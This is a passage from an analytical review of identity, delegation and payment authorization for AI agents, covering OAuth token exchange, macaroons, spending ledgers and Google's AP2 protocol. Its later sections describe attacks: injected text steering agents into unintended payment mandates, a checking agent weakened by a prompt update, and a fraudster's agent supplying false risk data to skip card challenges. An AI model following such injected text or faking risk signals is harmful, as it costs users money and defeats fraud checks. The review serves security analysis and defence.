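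The shop can respond by admitting only agents it knows, or only those on a list such as Visa's. This keeps out the 400, unless they get approved, but also honest developers who are new or too small to have sought approval. Meunier and Major warn against inferring from a missing signature that the sender is a bot, a human or someone trying to hide, since most web requests are unsigned.

### Where NIST's work stands

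NIST has spent 2026 asking how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In January, its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on agent security in general. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to build and document working examples with commercial products in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked for views on open questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should last longer than a single task, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval.

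Respondents to the January request broadly agreed on the direction. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials and limited permissions, with a way to revoke them at machine speed. Respondents saw NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity services, so they have a commercial interest in giving every agent an identity.

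The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting people's and agents' access tokens from theft and misuse. The series of posts that began in August continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

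The demonstration has not yet appeared. Galluzzo's listing still described the project as "planned", and the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", short for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, runs the project. It has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's initiatives are not binding, though regulators and large buyers often follow its frameworks.

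The bigger limitation for a shoe shop is the project's scope. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside organisations, where one company controls the agent and many of the systems it uses. Their proposed examples are office work, security and software development. A stranger's shopping assistant is an external agent from an untrusted source, which they leave to a possible later phase. According to NIST's August post, the consumer case is harder because the shop has little or no control over the agent's identity, and may not be able to tell it from a human if the user has shared her password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is working on credentials for agents that are bound to a user's identity, but NIST says the work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

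### The privacy cost of identifying every agent

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), an identity specialist, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for. Flanagan wrote the piece after an IETF meeting in San Francisco where identifying agents was a recurring theme.

How much an agent's identity reveals about a customer depends largely on how many people share it. If a million customers use an assistant that signs with one company key, the shop learns which assistant is calling and almost nothing about the customer. If each customer's agent has its own key, every shop it visits can recognise her, and shops that compare records can follow her between sites. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys tied to an individual and prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. They also recommend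 changing keys to limit tracking. But their protocol identifies an agent by its web address so that it remains recognisable when the key changes. If an agent has a personal address, a new key would hide very little.

NIST, however, wants agents' credentials bound to the user or system operating them, so that someone can be held accountable for a disputed payment. This is reasonable at checkout, where the shopper has to give her name and address anyway, but harder to justify while she is only browsing. A person can look around a shop, or its website if she doesn't log in, without telling anyone who she is. According to Cloudflare, an agent using Visa's protocol signs its request even when browsing a catalogue, so that the shop can verify that it acts for a specific cardholder. The shop could then know that a customer is interested before she has decided to buy, which would help it choose what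 price to show her.

Shops could avoid much of this problem by asking for the assistant's identity while it browses and the customer's only when it pays. Web Bot Auth allows this because it does not authenticate users. But shops may not choose to do this, because demanding the customer's identity earlier gives them better fraud and marketing data.

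## Design analysis: passing authority from a person to an agent and onward

A shop that has verified both the assistant's software and the customer's account still does not know whether the customer authorised this order. To show that she did, she has to pass some of her authority to the assistant in a form that the shop or her bank can check. The assistant may then pass part of that authority on to other agents. Programmers were delegating authority to software long before language models existed, and one well-known failure of such delegation dates from the 1970s.

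### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

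Hardy found no fault in the code, which was correct until Tymshare added the permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Patches did not help much. Forbidding the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and forbidding the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

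Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

A shopping assistant that reads reviews while logged in as its user is in much the same position as the compiler, because strangers supply text that influences how it uses the user's authority. The assistant is more vulnerable in one respect, because injected text can change what it does, whereas Tymshare's customer could only choose a file name. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to agents and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

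Capabilities help as long as the agent holds few of them. An assistant with a capability for one order to one address cannot send the goods elsewhere, whatever it reads. But if it holds capabilities for ten shops, a language model chooses which one to use, and injected text can influence that choice. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so if it had held capabilities, it would always have used the customer's for the customer's output.

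### How OAuth hands over authority

OAuth is the standard way to let one service use another without the user's password, as the budgeting app did earlier. Suppose a shopping assistant wants access to the shopper's account at a shop:

1. The assistant generates a random secret. It sends the shopper's browser to the shop's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, with the scope it wants and a hash of the secret.
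2. The shopper logs in on the shop's own page, reads what the assistant is asking for and approves.
3. The server sends a short-lived code back to the assistant through the browser.
4. The assistant sends the code and the secret directly to the server. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 1, and issues an access token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to its requests. The shop checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, and that its scope covers the request.

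Someone who intercepts the code in step 3 can't use it without the secret. The shopper can also cancel the assistant's access without changing her password.

The shopper does not have to be present after step 2. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) points out that OAuth already had to maintain access while the user was offline. But a calendar app that reads flight times at night uses its token for one predictable task, while an agent with a payment token decides what to buy.

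Scopes are too crude to control that decision. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an extension to OAuth, defines the scope parameter as a list of words separated by spaces, and each service decides what its own words mean. A shop that requires the scope "payments" checks whether that word is in the list, but the word doesn't include a limit to compare the price with. To enforce "these shoes, at most £120", the shop would need a product code, an amount, a currency, a rule on whether delivery counts, and a record of whether the assistant has already bought a pair. Someone could invent a scope called "size-8-shoes-max-120-pounds", but other shops would not understand it and the next customer would need a different one.

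Jones and colleagues' extension also treats a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every scope at every service. An agent that asks for three scopes at four services is therefore asking for 12 permissions, even if it needs only four.

Newer designs give permissions more structure. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, has fields for details such as an amount and a payee, and AP2 writes spending constraints into signed mandates. Both designs can express the £120 if the parties agree on what each field means.

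### Acting as someone and acting for someone

A traveller asks an AI travel agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for at most £600. The travel agent passes the work to a flight agent and a hotel agent, which also need authority. According to O'Reilly, later agents in such a chain typically either reuse the original token, which permits too much, or have no token, which leaves no trace of the handover.

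Token Exchange, the subject of *RFC 8693*, is the standard alternative. It works as follows:

1. The travel agent sends the authorization server the traveller's token. It can add a second token that identifies the hotel agent.
2. It can also specify the service where the hotel agent will use the new token, and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates the tokens and applies its own policy.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, which may have a narrower scope and a short life. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

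If the travel agent sends only the traveller's token, the result is impersonation, meaning the hotel site cannot tell the hotel agent from the traveller. If it also sends the hotel agent's token, the server can issue a delegation token that names the traveller as the subject and the hotel agent as the party acting for her. The standard lets the server decide whether to do so.

Impersonation need not give an agent more power than delegation does, since the server can limit the token's scope, lifetime or number of uses in both cases. But impersonation removes the record of who acted, just as when an assistant logs in with its user's password. South wants delegation to replace impersonation largely for this reason.

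Each further handover can add a layer to the record. After two handovers, the traveller's token might contain this:

```
subject: traveller
actor: hotel agent
    earlier actor: travel agent
```

However, the earlier actor has no effect on access. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and they describe earlier actors as "informational only". Suppose the hotel site has learned that this travel agent leaks card details. If the hotel agent is in good standing, the site is not allowed to refuse the token because the travel agent handled the request earlier.

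The rule is reasonable if the authorization server examines each exchange, because the server can then refuse the travel agent. The server can also check a field in the traveller's token that lists who may act for her. But South wants the last service in a chain to verify the whole path back to the user. Under *RFC 8693*, doing so would give the service a better log but no new grounds for refusing a request.

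The path is also only as reliable as the servers that record it. In the basic standard, the server writes the list of actors and the actors do not sign it. When a chain runs through several companies, each with its own server, the hotel site has to trust all of them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) finds no common rules for preserving and validating the path, and proposes six formats that differ in how much of it they reveal. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar gap across OAuth's different token types. Both documents are drafts, so a hotel site cannot yet rely on either.

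### Delegation that the user signs

South and colleagues propose a design with three tokens, in which the user signs the delegation herself. The first token identifies the user and is the same one used in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, contains hashes of the other two, the limits placed on the agent, an expiry time and, if needed, an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled the token.

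When the travel agent presents these tokens, a booking site verifies the traveller's signature, confirms that the hashes match the two identity tokens, and checks that the request is within the limits. An attacker cannot attach the traveller's delegation to a different agent, because the hash of that agent's token would not match. This gives stronger evidence of permission than Visa's scheme in the previous section, where an agent's signature showed only that the agent claimed to have permission.

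South and colleagues propose that a language model draft the limits on an agent by translating the user's plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews and corrects. They do not trust a model to enforce the plain instructions directly, because terms such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. They also prefer limits on which resources an agent can access to limits on which tasks it may do. A program can restrict an agent to one booking site and one account without any knowledge of travel, but it cannot enforce an instruction such as "find a quiet hotel".

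The review could catch the shoe-size mistake from the previous section if the translated rule read "US size 8" and the shopper noticed. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work, so the paper does not show how often a model gets the rules wrong or how often users notice.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Token Exchange requires the travel agent to contact a server whenever it wants a narrower token for another agent. Macaroons avoid this request. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them as an improved kind of cookie for cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). Anyone holding an ordinary cookie can pass it on only with all its authority, but the holder of a macaroon can add restrictions first (Hacking Distributed, 2014).

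The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the string for a new message, and the string does not reveal the key. Suppose the traveller's payment provider has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier, id, and computes a first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

To add a restriction c₁, such as "payment of at most £600", the provider uses the first signature as the key for the next:

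s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

It gives the travel agent id, c₁ and s₁, but not K or s₀. The travel agent now wants the hotel agent to pay only hotels. It adds the restriction c₂, "hotels only", and computes

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

The hotel agent receives id, c₁, c₂ and s₂. When it makes a payment, the provider recomputes the chain from K and checks that the result equals s₂. The provider then tests the payment against every restriction and refuses it if any fails.

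The hotel agent can narrow its authority further, because it has s₂ and can use it as the key for a new restriction. To remove "hotels only" or change it to "hotels and casinos", the agent would need s₁, and computing s₁ from s₂ would mean breaking HMAC. Adding "payment of at most £5,000" has no effect, since the £600 restriction still applies. If P is the set of payments that a macaroon permits and C is the set that satisfies the added restriction, the new macaroon permits only P ∩ C, which is never larger than P.

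This guarantee covers an agent that has only the narrower macaroon. If the travel agent also gives the hotel agent its own broader macaroon, by mistake or because someone has tricked it, the added restriction no longer limits the hotel agent. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a thief can use a stolen one, as happened with the access tokens stolen from the chatbot Drift. A restriction that requires the holder to prove it has a particular key can reduce this risk.

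Verifying a macaroon requires K, so a hotel without that key must ask the provider to do it. South also discusses Biscuits, a related format that uses public-key signatures, which let anyone with the issuer's public key verify a token. Macaroons can carry ordinary OAuth fields such as scope and expiry as restrictions, but they have no formal standard, as Madden (2024) notes in a presentation.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the original scope, while the cryptography only stops later agents from expanding it. If the travel agent's model decides that the hotel agent needs "hotels, restaurants and taxis", the macaroon will authorize all three.

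### Two valid tokens and £1,200

The travel agent has no price for the flight yet, so it gives the flight agent and the hotel agent a token each, both capped at £600. Each token works for one payment. The flight agent pays £600 for a seat, and the hotel agent pays £600 for a room. Every signature is valid and each payment is within its cap, but the two agents have spent £1,200 in total, twice the £600 budget.

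Narrowing worked here, since neither sub-agent could make a payment that the travel agent's own token would have forbidden. But a limit on the total depends on what others have already spent, and a token contains no record of that. In general, n tokens that each allow k payments of up to c allow total spending of up to n × k × c.

The travel agent could divide the money in advance, with £350 for the flight and £250 for the hotel. This would keep the total within £600, but it would also rule out a £380 flight with a £200 room, which together cost only £580. Enforcing the £600 limit without fixing the split requires a shared record of how much money remains.

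| | Two caps of £600 | Caps of £350 and £250 | Shared record of £600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agents can spend | £1,200 | £600 | £600 |
| Can they book the £380 flight and £200 room? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must every payment go through one shared record? | No | No | Yes |

Even a shared record can fail if agents first read it and then pay. Both sub-agents may ask at the same moment, both may see £600 available, and both may go ahead. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, therefore propose to reserve the money before payment. A ledger keeps the amount spent, S, and the amount reserved, R. It accepts a new payment x under a budget B only if

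S + R + x ≤ B,

and adds x to R in the same indivisible step. No other request can read the balance between the check and the update. If the flight agent reserves £380 first, the hotel agent can still reserve £200, but the ledger refuses it £250.

The reservation is one part of a longer procedure:

1. The agent proposes a payment. It has no access to the account itself.
2. The system writes the details in a fixed format, including the payee, the destination account and the amount, and computes a hash of them.
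3. It checks the payment against the agent's limits and confirms that nobody has withdrawn the agent's authority.
4. It reserves the amount.
5. It issues a credential for this payment alone, which expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The software that submits the payment recomputes the hash from the actual instruction. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the money.

Blackburn and colleagues describe a case where two requests for $4,000 arrive together while an agent has $5,000 left for the month. The ledger handles them one at a time, reserving money for one and refusing the other. They also point out that if the connection drops after step 6, the payment may already have gone through, so the system has to check before trying again to avoid paying twice.

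The reasoning is sound, but the paper describes a vendor's design and reports no tests. The ledger protects only payments that go through it, so a sub-agent with access to another card can still overspend. Reservations can also block legitimate spending. A faulty hotel agent could reserve the whole £600 and never pay, leaving the flight agent with nothing until the reservation expires. In the worked case, the agent is not allowed to pass its authority on. For the Lisbon trip, the ledger would have to charge both sub-agents to the travel agent's budget.

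Macaroons can work with such a ledger because a macaroon can carry a restriction that requires fresh approval from another service, such as the one that tracks the budget. The travel agent could still create the tokens without contacting anyone, but each payment would have to wait for the budget service's response.

Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous requests can defeat payment limits even when no AI is involved. They argue that agent commerce makes the problem "operationally urgent rather than novel". Their view is consistent with the sceptical argument that agents mostly need controls companies already know, though households rarely have a reservation ledger.

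### Taking authority back

The traveller cancels her trip and withdraws the travel agent's access, but the sub-agents still have their tokens. Token Exchange treats each exchange as a single event that does not tie the new token to the old one, and it leaves each implementation to decide whether revoking one also revokes the other. Unless the server tracks which tokens were exchanged for which, the hotel agent's token may work until it expires.

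South considers revocation along a chain largely unsolved and thinks it is hardest for tokens that agents narrow without contacting a server. This seems too pessimistic for macaroons that a single provider checks. Every macaroon derived from the travel agent's has the same identifier, so the provider can cancel them all by refusing that identifier. The problem remains when many services verify tokens themselves, as with Biscuits, because each service must be notified of the cancellation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework sends such notices in near real time, but only to services that have adopted it.

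Short token lifetimes limit the damage less for an agent than for a human user. An agent that makes one £5 payment a second can spend £1,500 in the five minutes before its token expires. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead. With a limit of three payments, the agent could spend at most £15, however fast it acted. But this limit also depends on history, so some service has to count the token's uses, including those of any copies.

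Blackburn and colleagues let services rely on a recent record of cancellations when the risk is low. The record's age must stay below a maximum:

current time − time of record ≤ maximum age.

If the maximum is ten minutes, a cancelled agent might continue for up to ten minutes. A new payee or an irreversible payment requires a live check.

An agent can have authority from two sources. For example, the traveller's employer might use the same hotel agent for business trips. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cancels individual links in a network of delegations, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path remains. The employer would probably want this, but if the traveller cancelled her own link, she might wrongly conclude that she had shut the agent off altogether.

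All of this depends on having a separate token to cancel. A later version of *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, for storing users' logins as browser cookies. That made it harder for users to withdraw or restrict the agent's access, or to see afterwards what it had done.

### Asking the user too often

When limits are hard to write in advance, designers may be tempted to ask the user to approve each action instead. South gives the example of an advertising agent that receives one instruction to reallocate a budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. If a person took ten seconds to review each of 200 changes, approving them all would take 33 minutes. People asked for so many approvals tend to give them without reading, which South calls consent fatigue. This would defeat the purpose of the check, though neither of the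 two papers that South led measures how quickly it happens.

One remedy is to ask only about exceptions. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, a company's purchasing agent may pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month without asking. For a new vendor or a larger amount, someone authorized to make the payment must approve that exact transaction. If a fraudster changes the vendor's bank account afterwards, the hash changes and the approval no longer counts. The approval does not raise the agent's standing limits, so the next large payment needs its own approval.

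This makes prompts rarer, and people may take rare prompts more seriously. But an attacker who controls the agent can make five $5,000 payments a month to approved vendors before anyone has to approve one. Lower thresholds would reduce that loss but bring back some of the prompts.

The timing of a prompt also matters. South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets an agent send a request to the user's phone and continue other work while it waits. The traveller could then compare two flights after dinner, but the cheaper one might sell out before they answer.

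### Permitted payments that nobody wanted

Even when all these protections work, the hotel agent can make a bad purchase within its limits, as the shopping agent could with the overpriced £119 shoes. For example, it could spend £200 booking a hotel falsely listed as being in the centre of Lisbon.

South and colleagues claim only that permissions limit the harm a tricked or misaligned model can do. The traveller, for example, could lose at most £600. Blackburn and colleagues likewise list among their remaining risks an authorised person approving a payment after being lied to about its purpose.

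Limits are slightly more useful if they keep decisions reversible. If the agent could book only rooms with free cancellation, the traveller could undo the booking after looking at a map. However, such a room may cost more, and she has to look at the map before the cancellation deadline.

If she looks too late, somebody has to bear the loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether its authority was valid. The hotel could still use the traveller's signed delegation as evidence that she had let an agent book for her. Her best reply would be that the listing was false, and she would need a copy of what the agent read to prove it.

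## Protocol analysis: what Google's Agent Payments Protocol proves and leaves open

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to give shops and banks something to check when an agent pays. If a shopper wants running shoes in size 8 for at most £120, those requirements go into a signed mandate, and the parties to the sale check the order against it before they take her money. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups will continue developing the standard. Version 0.2 was still current in late November, when *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on limiting wrong payments in batches, cited it.

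AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, divides the work among five roles.

| Role | In the shoe purchase | May a language model handle its messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The assistant, which finds the shoes and drafts the mandates | Yes, AP2 expects this |
| Merchant | The shop, which signs the order and checks the mandate for it | Yes |
| Credential provider | The wallet or bank that supplies the means of payment | Yes |
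| Merchant payment processor | The firm that takes the payment for the shop | Yes |
| Trusted surface | The screen where she reads and approves a mandate | No |

According to the AP2 specification, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker" wherever a language model handles messages. This is a sensible assumption, because a shop can't tell whether an agent is following injected text, has a bug or works for a dishonest developer. AP2 handles all these cases the same way. The agent may draft a mandate, but it must get the user's consent through the trusted surface. Every check must run in ordinary deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

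One company may play several roles, or all five. If the assistant's developer also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, the shopper depends on that developer to check its own agent.

### When the shopper is there to approve

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example for a user who is present. Applied to the £112 running shoes, it goes like this:

1. The assistant puts the shoes in a cart. The shop writes out the order, called the checkout, and signs it.
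2. The assistant asks the credential provider which cards the shopper has, and picks one.
3. It drafts two mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. The checkout mandate authorises the order and is meant for the shop. The payment mandate authorises the payment and is meant for the credential provider and the processor.
4. The trusted surface shows her both mandates, asks for her fingerprint and signs them.
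5. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
6. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the order it signed and asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and charges the card. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

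Both mandates are closed, which means that they authorise one particular order. A hash ties them together. If J is the complete text of the checkout, including the shop's signature, then by default

h = SHA-256(J).

The checkout mandate carries h in a field called `checkout_hash`, and the payment mandate carries the same value as `transaction_id`. If the shop raises the price to £118 after she has approved £112, it has to sign a new checkout with a different hash, and neither mandate will match it. The hashes also won't match if a thief attaches her payment mandate to an order for headphones. UK banks' approval codes are specific to an amount and a payee, while AP2's hash covers everything in the checkout, which in the documentation's sample includes the exact product and a 30-day return policy.

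The hash also hides the contents of her order from her bank, since the payment mandate lists the payee and the amount but not the goods. If identical orders always had identical hashes, someone could compile a table of known orders and their hashes and look hers up. AP2 therefore requires shops to use a signature scheme that produces a different signature each time.

Step 4 does not specify whose key signs. The shopper may sign with her own key, or the assistant's developer may sign with its key, in which case shops and banks keep a list of developers they trust. The developer's signature shows that the developer claims she approved, which is weaker evidence than the user-signed delegation that South and colleagues propose. A shopper who disputes the purchase could say that the developer never asked her.

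The specification notes that shops can often use an ordinary checkout page instead of this flow, because the buyer sees the final order. Mandates are more useful when she isn't there.

### When she leaves it to the assistant

Suppose the shoes cost £135, and she wants them if the price falls to £120 or less. She approves open mandates, which set limits for an order that does not exist yet:

1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate (this shop, one pair in size 8, either of two colours) and an open payment mandate (this card, this payee, at most £120).
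2. The trusted surface shows her both, obtains her consent and signs them. Each contains the assistant's public key, so another agent cannot use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. She leaves. A week later the price drops to £112, and the shop signs a checkout.
4. The assistant draws up closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own private key. They share the hash h as before, and a further hash ties each closed mandate to its open one.
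5. The assistant sends both payment mandates to the credential provider and both checkout mandates to the shop. Each recipient checks the closed mandate against the limits in the open one.
6. The payment goes ahead as before.

The shop does not receive the £120 limit before it sets its price, unless the assistant reveals the limit while shopping. If the shop is unsure what she wants, it can also refuse and require her to come back to confirm.

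AP2 defines two limits for the checkout mandate, one on merchants and one on items, and developers can add others if they specify how to evaluate them. The limit on items is a list of product codes, which software can check exactly. The list cannot express "comfortable running shoes", so someone has to pick the products before the shopper leaves, and that will usually be the assistant. A sample open mandate in the documentation lists a trainer under the title "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" and gives the size, a women's 9, only in the product code. If the trusted surface displayed only titles, the shopper would approve the trainer without seeing its size.

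Only the shop checks which product is being bought. The credential provider checks the price against the user's limit, but it has only a hash of the order, so it can't tell which product the order is for. If a dishonest shop tricked the assistant into signing for a different product, nobody else would notice before the payment went through.

The mismatch should become apparent in a dispute, when someone compares the open mandate with the signed checkout. But the specification names only the assistant and the shop as possible sources of the checkout mandate, and leaves its storage and retrieval to others. The shop cannot substitute another order, because that order's hash would not match the one in the payment mandate, but it could still fail to produce the original.

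Version 0.2 also does not cover an assistant that passes its mandate to another shopping agent. A traveller whose travel agent hands work to a flight agent and a hotel agent would need another way to control them.

### Using a mandate twice

Version 0.1 focused on purchases made with the user present. It had three mandates, for intent, cart and payment, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a gateway that verifies AP2 mandates. The cart mandate recorded the merchant's offer, much as the signed checkout does now.

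Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a paper from eBay, found that this version left implementers to solve two problems. The first was replay, in which a mandate is used more than once. For example, an assistant sends a payment, the connection times out and the assistant tries again. Both requests carry the same valid mandate, and AP2 did not require the recipient to refuse the second. The second problem was a failure of context binding, in which an agent or a thief uses a mandate meant for one merchant or task for another. This could happen where several merchants share a payment processor. If developers had left mandates in their debugging logs, an attacker could take them from there without breaking any encryption.

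Lan and colleagues' repair is a verifier that every request must pass on its way to the shop. After checking the signature and the expiry time, it computes

context = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

where ‖ means joining the texts end to end. The signed mandate contains the same hash for the purchase it was made for, and the verifier refuses the request if the two differ. The mandate also contains a nonce, which the verifier checks and records in one indivisible step.

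In simulations, a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. The full verifier, which also checked nonces and context hashes, stopped all of them without refusing any legitimate request. Nonces alone missed redirected mandates, and context hashes alone missed plain replays. These results are weak evidence about real payments, because the baseline lacked both checks by design and a rule against repeated nonces necessarily catches them. The time overhead is more informative, at about 3.8 milliseconds per request with 10,000 requests a second.

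The verifier also rejects mandates older than a set limit. Lan and colleagues use 60 seconds, which suits a closed mandate because the assistant signs it just before paying. The same limit would rule out an open mandate under which the assistant waits a week for a price to fall.

Version 0.2 fixes much of this. A payment mandate is now valid for only one signed checkout, an open mandate works only with the named agent's key, and the documentation's sample closed mandate names its intended recipient and includes a nonce. But AP2 gives one important rule to the shopping agent, which must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. AP2 treats this agent as a potential attacker, so the agent might ignore the rule.

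The credential provider can enforce the rule if it keeps a record of the open mandates it has seen. It needs this record anyway to apply AP2's limits on total budgets and repeat purchases. But if a mandate allows cards from two providers, neither can see what the assistant has presented to the other unless they share records. The shopper could then end up with two pairs of shoes, just as the traveller with a £600 budget could end up with £1,200 of bookings.

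### What a valid set of mandates establishes

If nobody has stolen a key and the shop, the credential provider and the processor all do their checks, together they can conclude that the shop offered this exact order and that the payment belongs to it. They can also conclude that the shopper, or a developer vouching for her, approved either the order or a set of limits that the order satisfies. So an assistant with a £120 mandate cannot make a £180 payment, whatever it has read.

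They cannot conclude that she wanted these shoes. The mandates do not contain the reviews, search results and messages that led the assistant to choose the shoes, so they are all valid even though the £119 pair is worth £50. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) makes this point about AP2 and several related schemes, which authenticate parties or link documents together but do not inspect what the merchant has written.

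A verified set is evidence of what the trusted surface signed. The specification slightly overstates this by calling the set evidence of what the user "saw", because the surface may not have displayed everything and the user may not have looked.

### Forty-eight threats

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined what can go wrong around the signatures. They took it for granted that attackers cannot forge a signature or find two orders with the same hash. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes, and distinguished five ways to deploy AP2:

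- one agent on each side, as in Google's samples
- one agent on each side, each with its own MCP server for tools
- a team of specialised agents on each side
- a marketplace that presents many sellers under one identity
- one MCP server that both the buyer's and the seller's agents use

For each deployment, they asked who might attack, at what point, with what access and for what purpose. They identified 48 threats this way. As a check, they ran a separate threat-modelling tool on the same five deployments. The tool missed 16 of these threats and found no new ones.

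They scored each threat with the formula

score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2.

C is a conventional severity score from 0 to 10. A, also from 0 to 10, measures how much features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, contribute to the threat. The factor is 0.97 because the evidence consists of demonstrations and includes no attacks on live systems. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high. For text that misleads an agent before it signs, C is 8.3 and A is 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2.

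Eight threats reached the high band in at least one deployment:

| Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poisoned context | Text or tool results lead the agent to draft a mandate the user did not intend |
| Manipulated tool arguments | A tool's output puts the wrong values into a mandate or sways a check |
| Prompt drift | An update to an agent's instructions loosens a safeguard |
| Tool confusion | The agent sends data to a server whose tool has a look-alike name |
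| Caller confusion | A shared component cannot tell which role is making a request |
| Protocol downgrade | A look-alike address makes the agent fall back to version 0.1 |
| False risk data | The agent supplies its own fraud signals |
| Mixed-up merchants | A credential provider gives one merchant a payment token that belongs to another's customer |

The ranking reflects both how severe a threat is and how much it depends on the features of agents. Replaying a mandate has a conventional severity of 8.9, above that of poisoned context, but it scores only 6.3 with a single agent on each side because it depends less on those features. A threat with the worst conventional score and no dependence on them would score 4.9. A company deciding what to fix first should therefore not leave replay until last. Eight other raters applied the scheme to samples of the threats and chose the original severity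 band in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that people can use the scheme consistently, but not that it predicts losses.

### An $80 camera and a stolen card

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so Aviv and colleagues built a testbed and ran five attack demonstrations in it. Some of the attacks combine several threats, so together the five cover all eight threats rated high.

In the most elaborate one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and plans to be away when the agent buys it. A separate agent has the job of comparing draft mandates with the request and raising an alarm if they differ. The attack then proceeds as follows:

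1. A routine update has changed that agent's instructions, so it now accepts differences that the circumstances seem to justify.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the open payment mandate, which now allows $80 and any payee.
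4. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm. The trusted surface presents the $80 as headroom, and the user approves.
5. The merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80. The shopping agent signs the closed mandates, and every check passes.

Aviv and colleagues propose breaking the chain at several points. The developer should treat an agent's instructions as part of each software release and record every change to them, and ordinary code should determine when to raise an alarm. The agent may take a price from a merchant's text but should never use that text to justify a higher limit. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, say clearly when the payee is unrestricted, and reject any maximum above the user's limit.

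This last measure is the strongest, but it depends on where the trusted surface gets the user's limit. If the user typed "$50" only into a chat with the shopping agent, the surface has to rely on the figure that agent reports. The user would need to enter the limit on the trusted surface herself, or at least notice that the $80 on the screen is wrong.

The demonstration with false risk data works without misleading a user. A fraudster with a stolen card number runs his own shopping agent to avoid the passcode challenge. In AP2's reference code, the agent fills in a field called `risk_data`, which is sent with the payment mandate. No recipient checks where the values came from. The fraudster enters a low risk score and a false claim that the cardholder has already passed a challenge. The credential provider then releases a payment token, and the processor skips the challenge.

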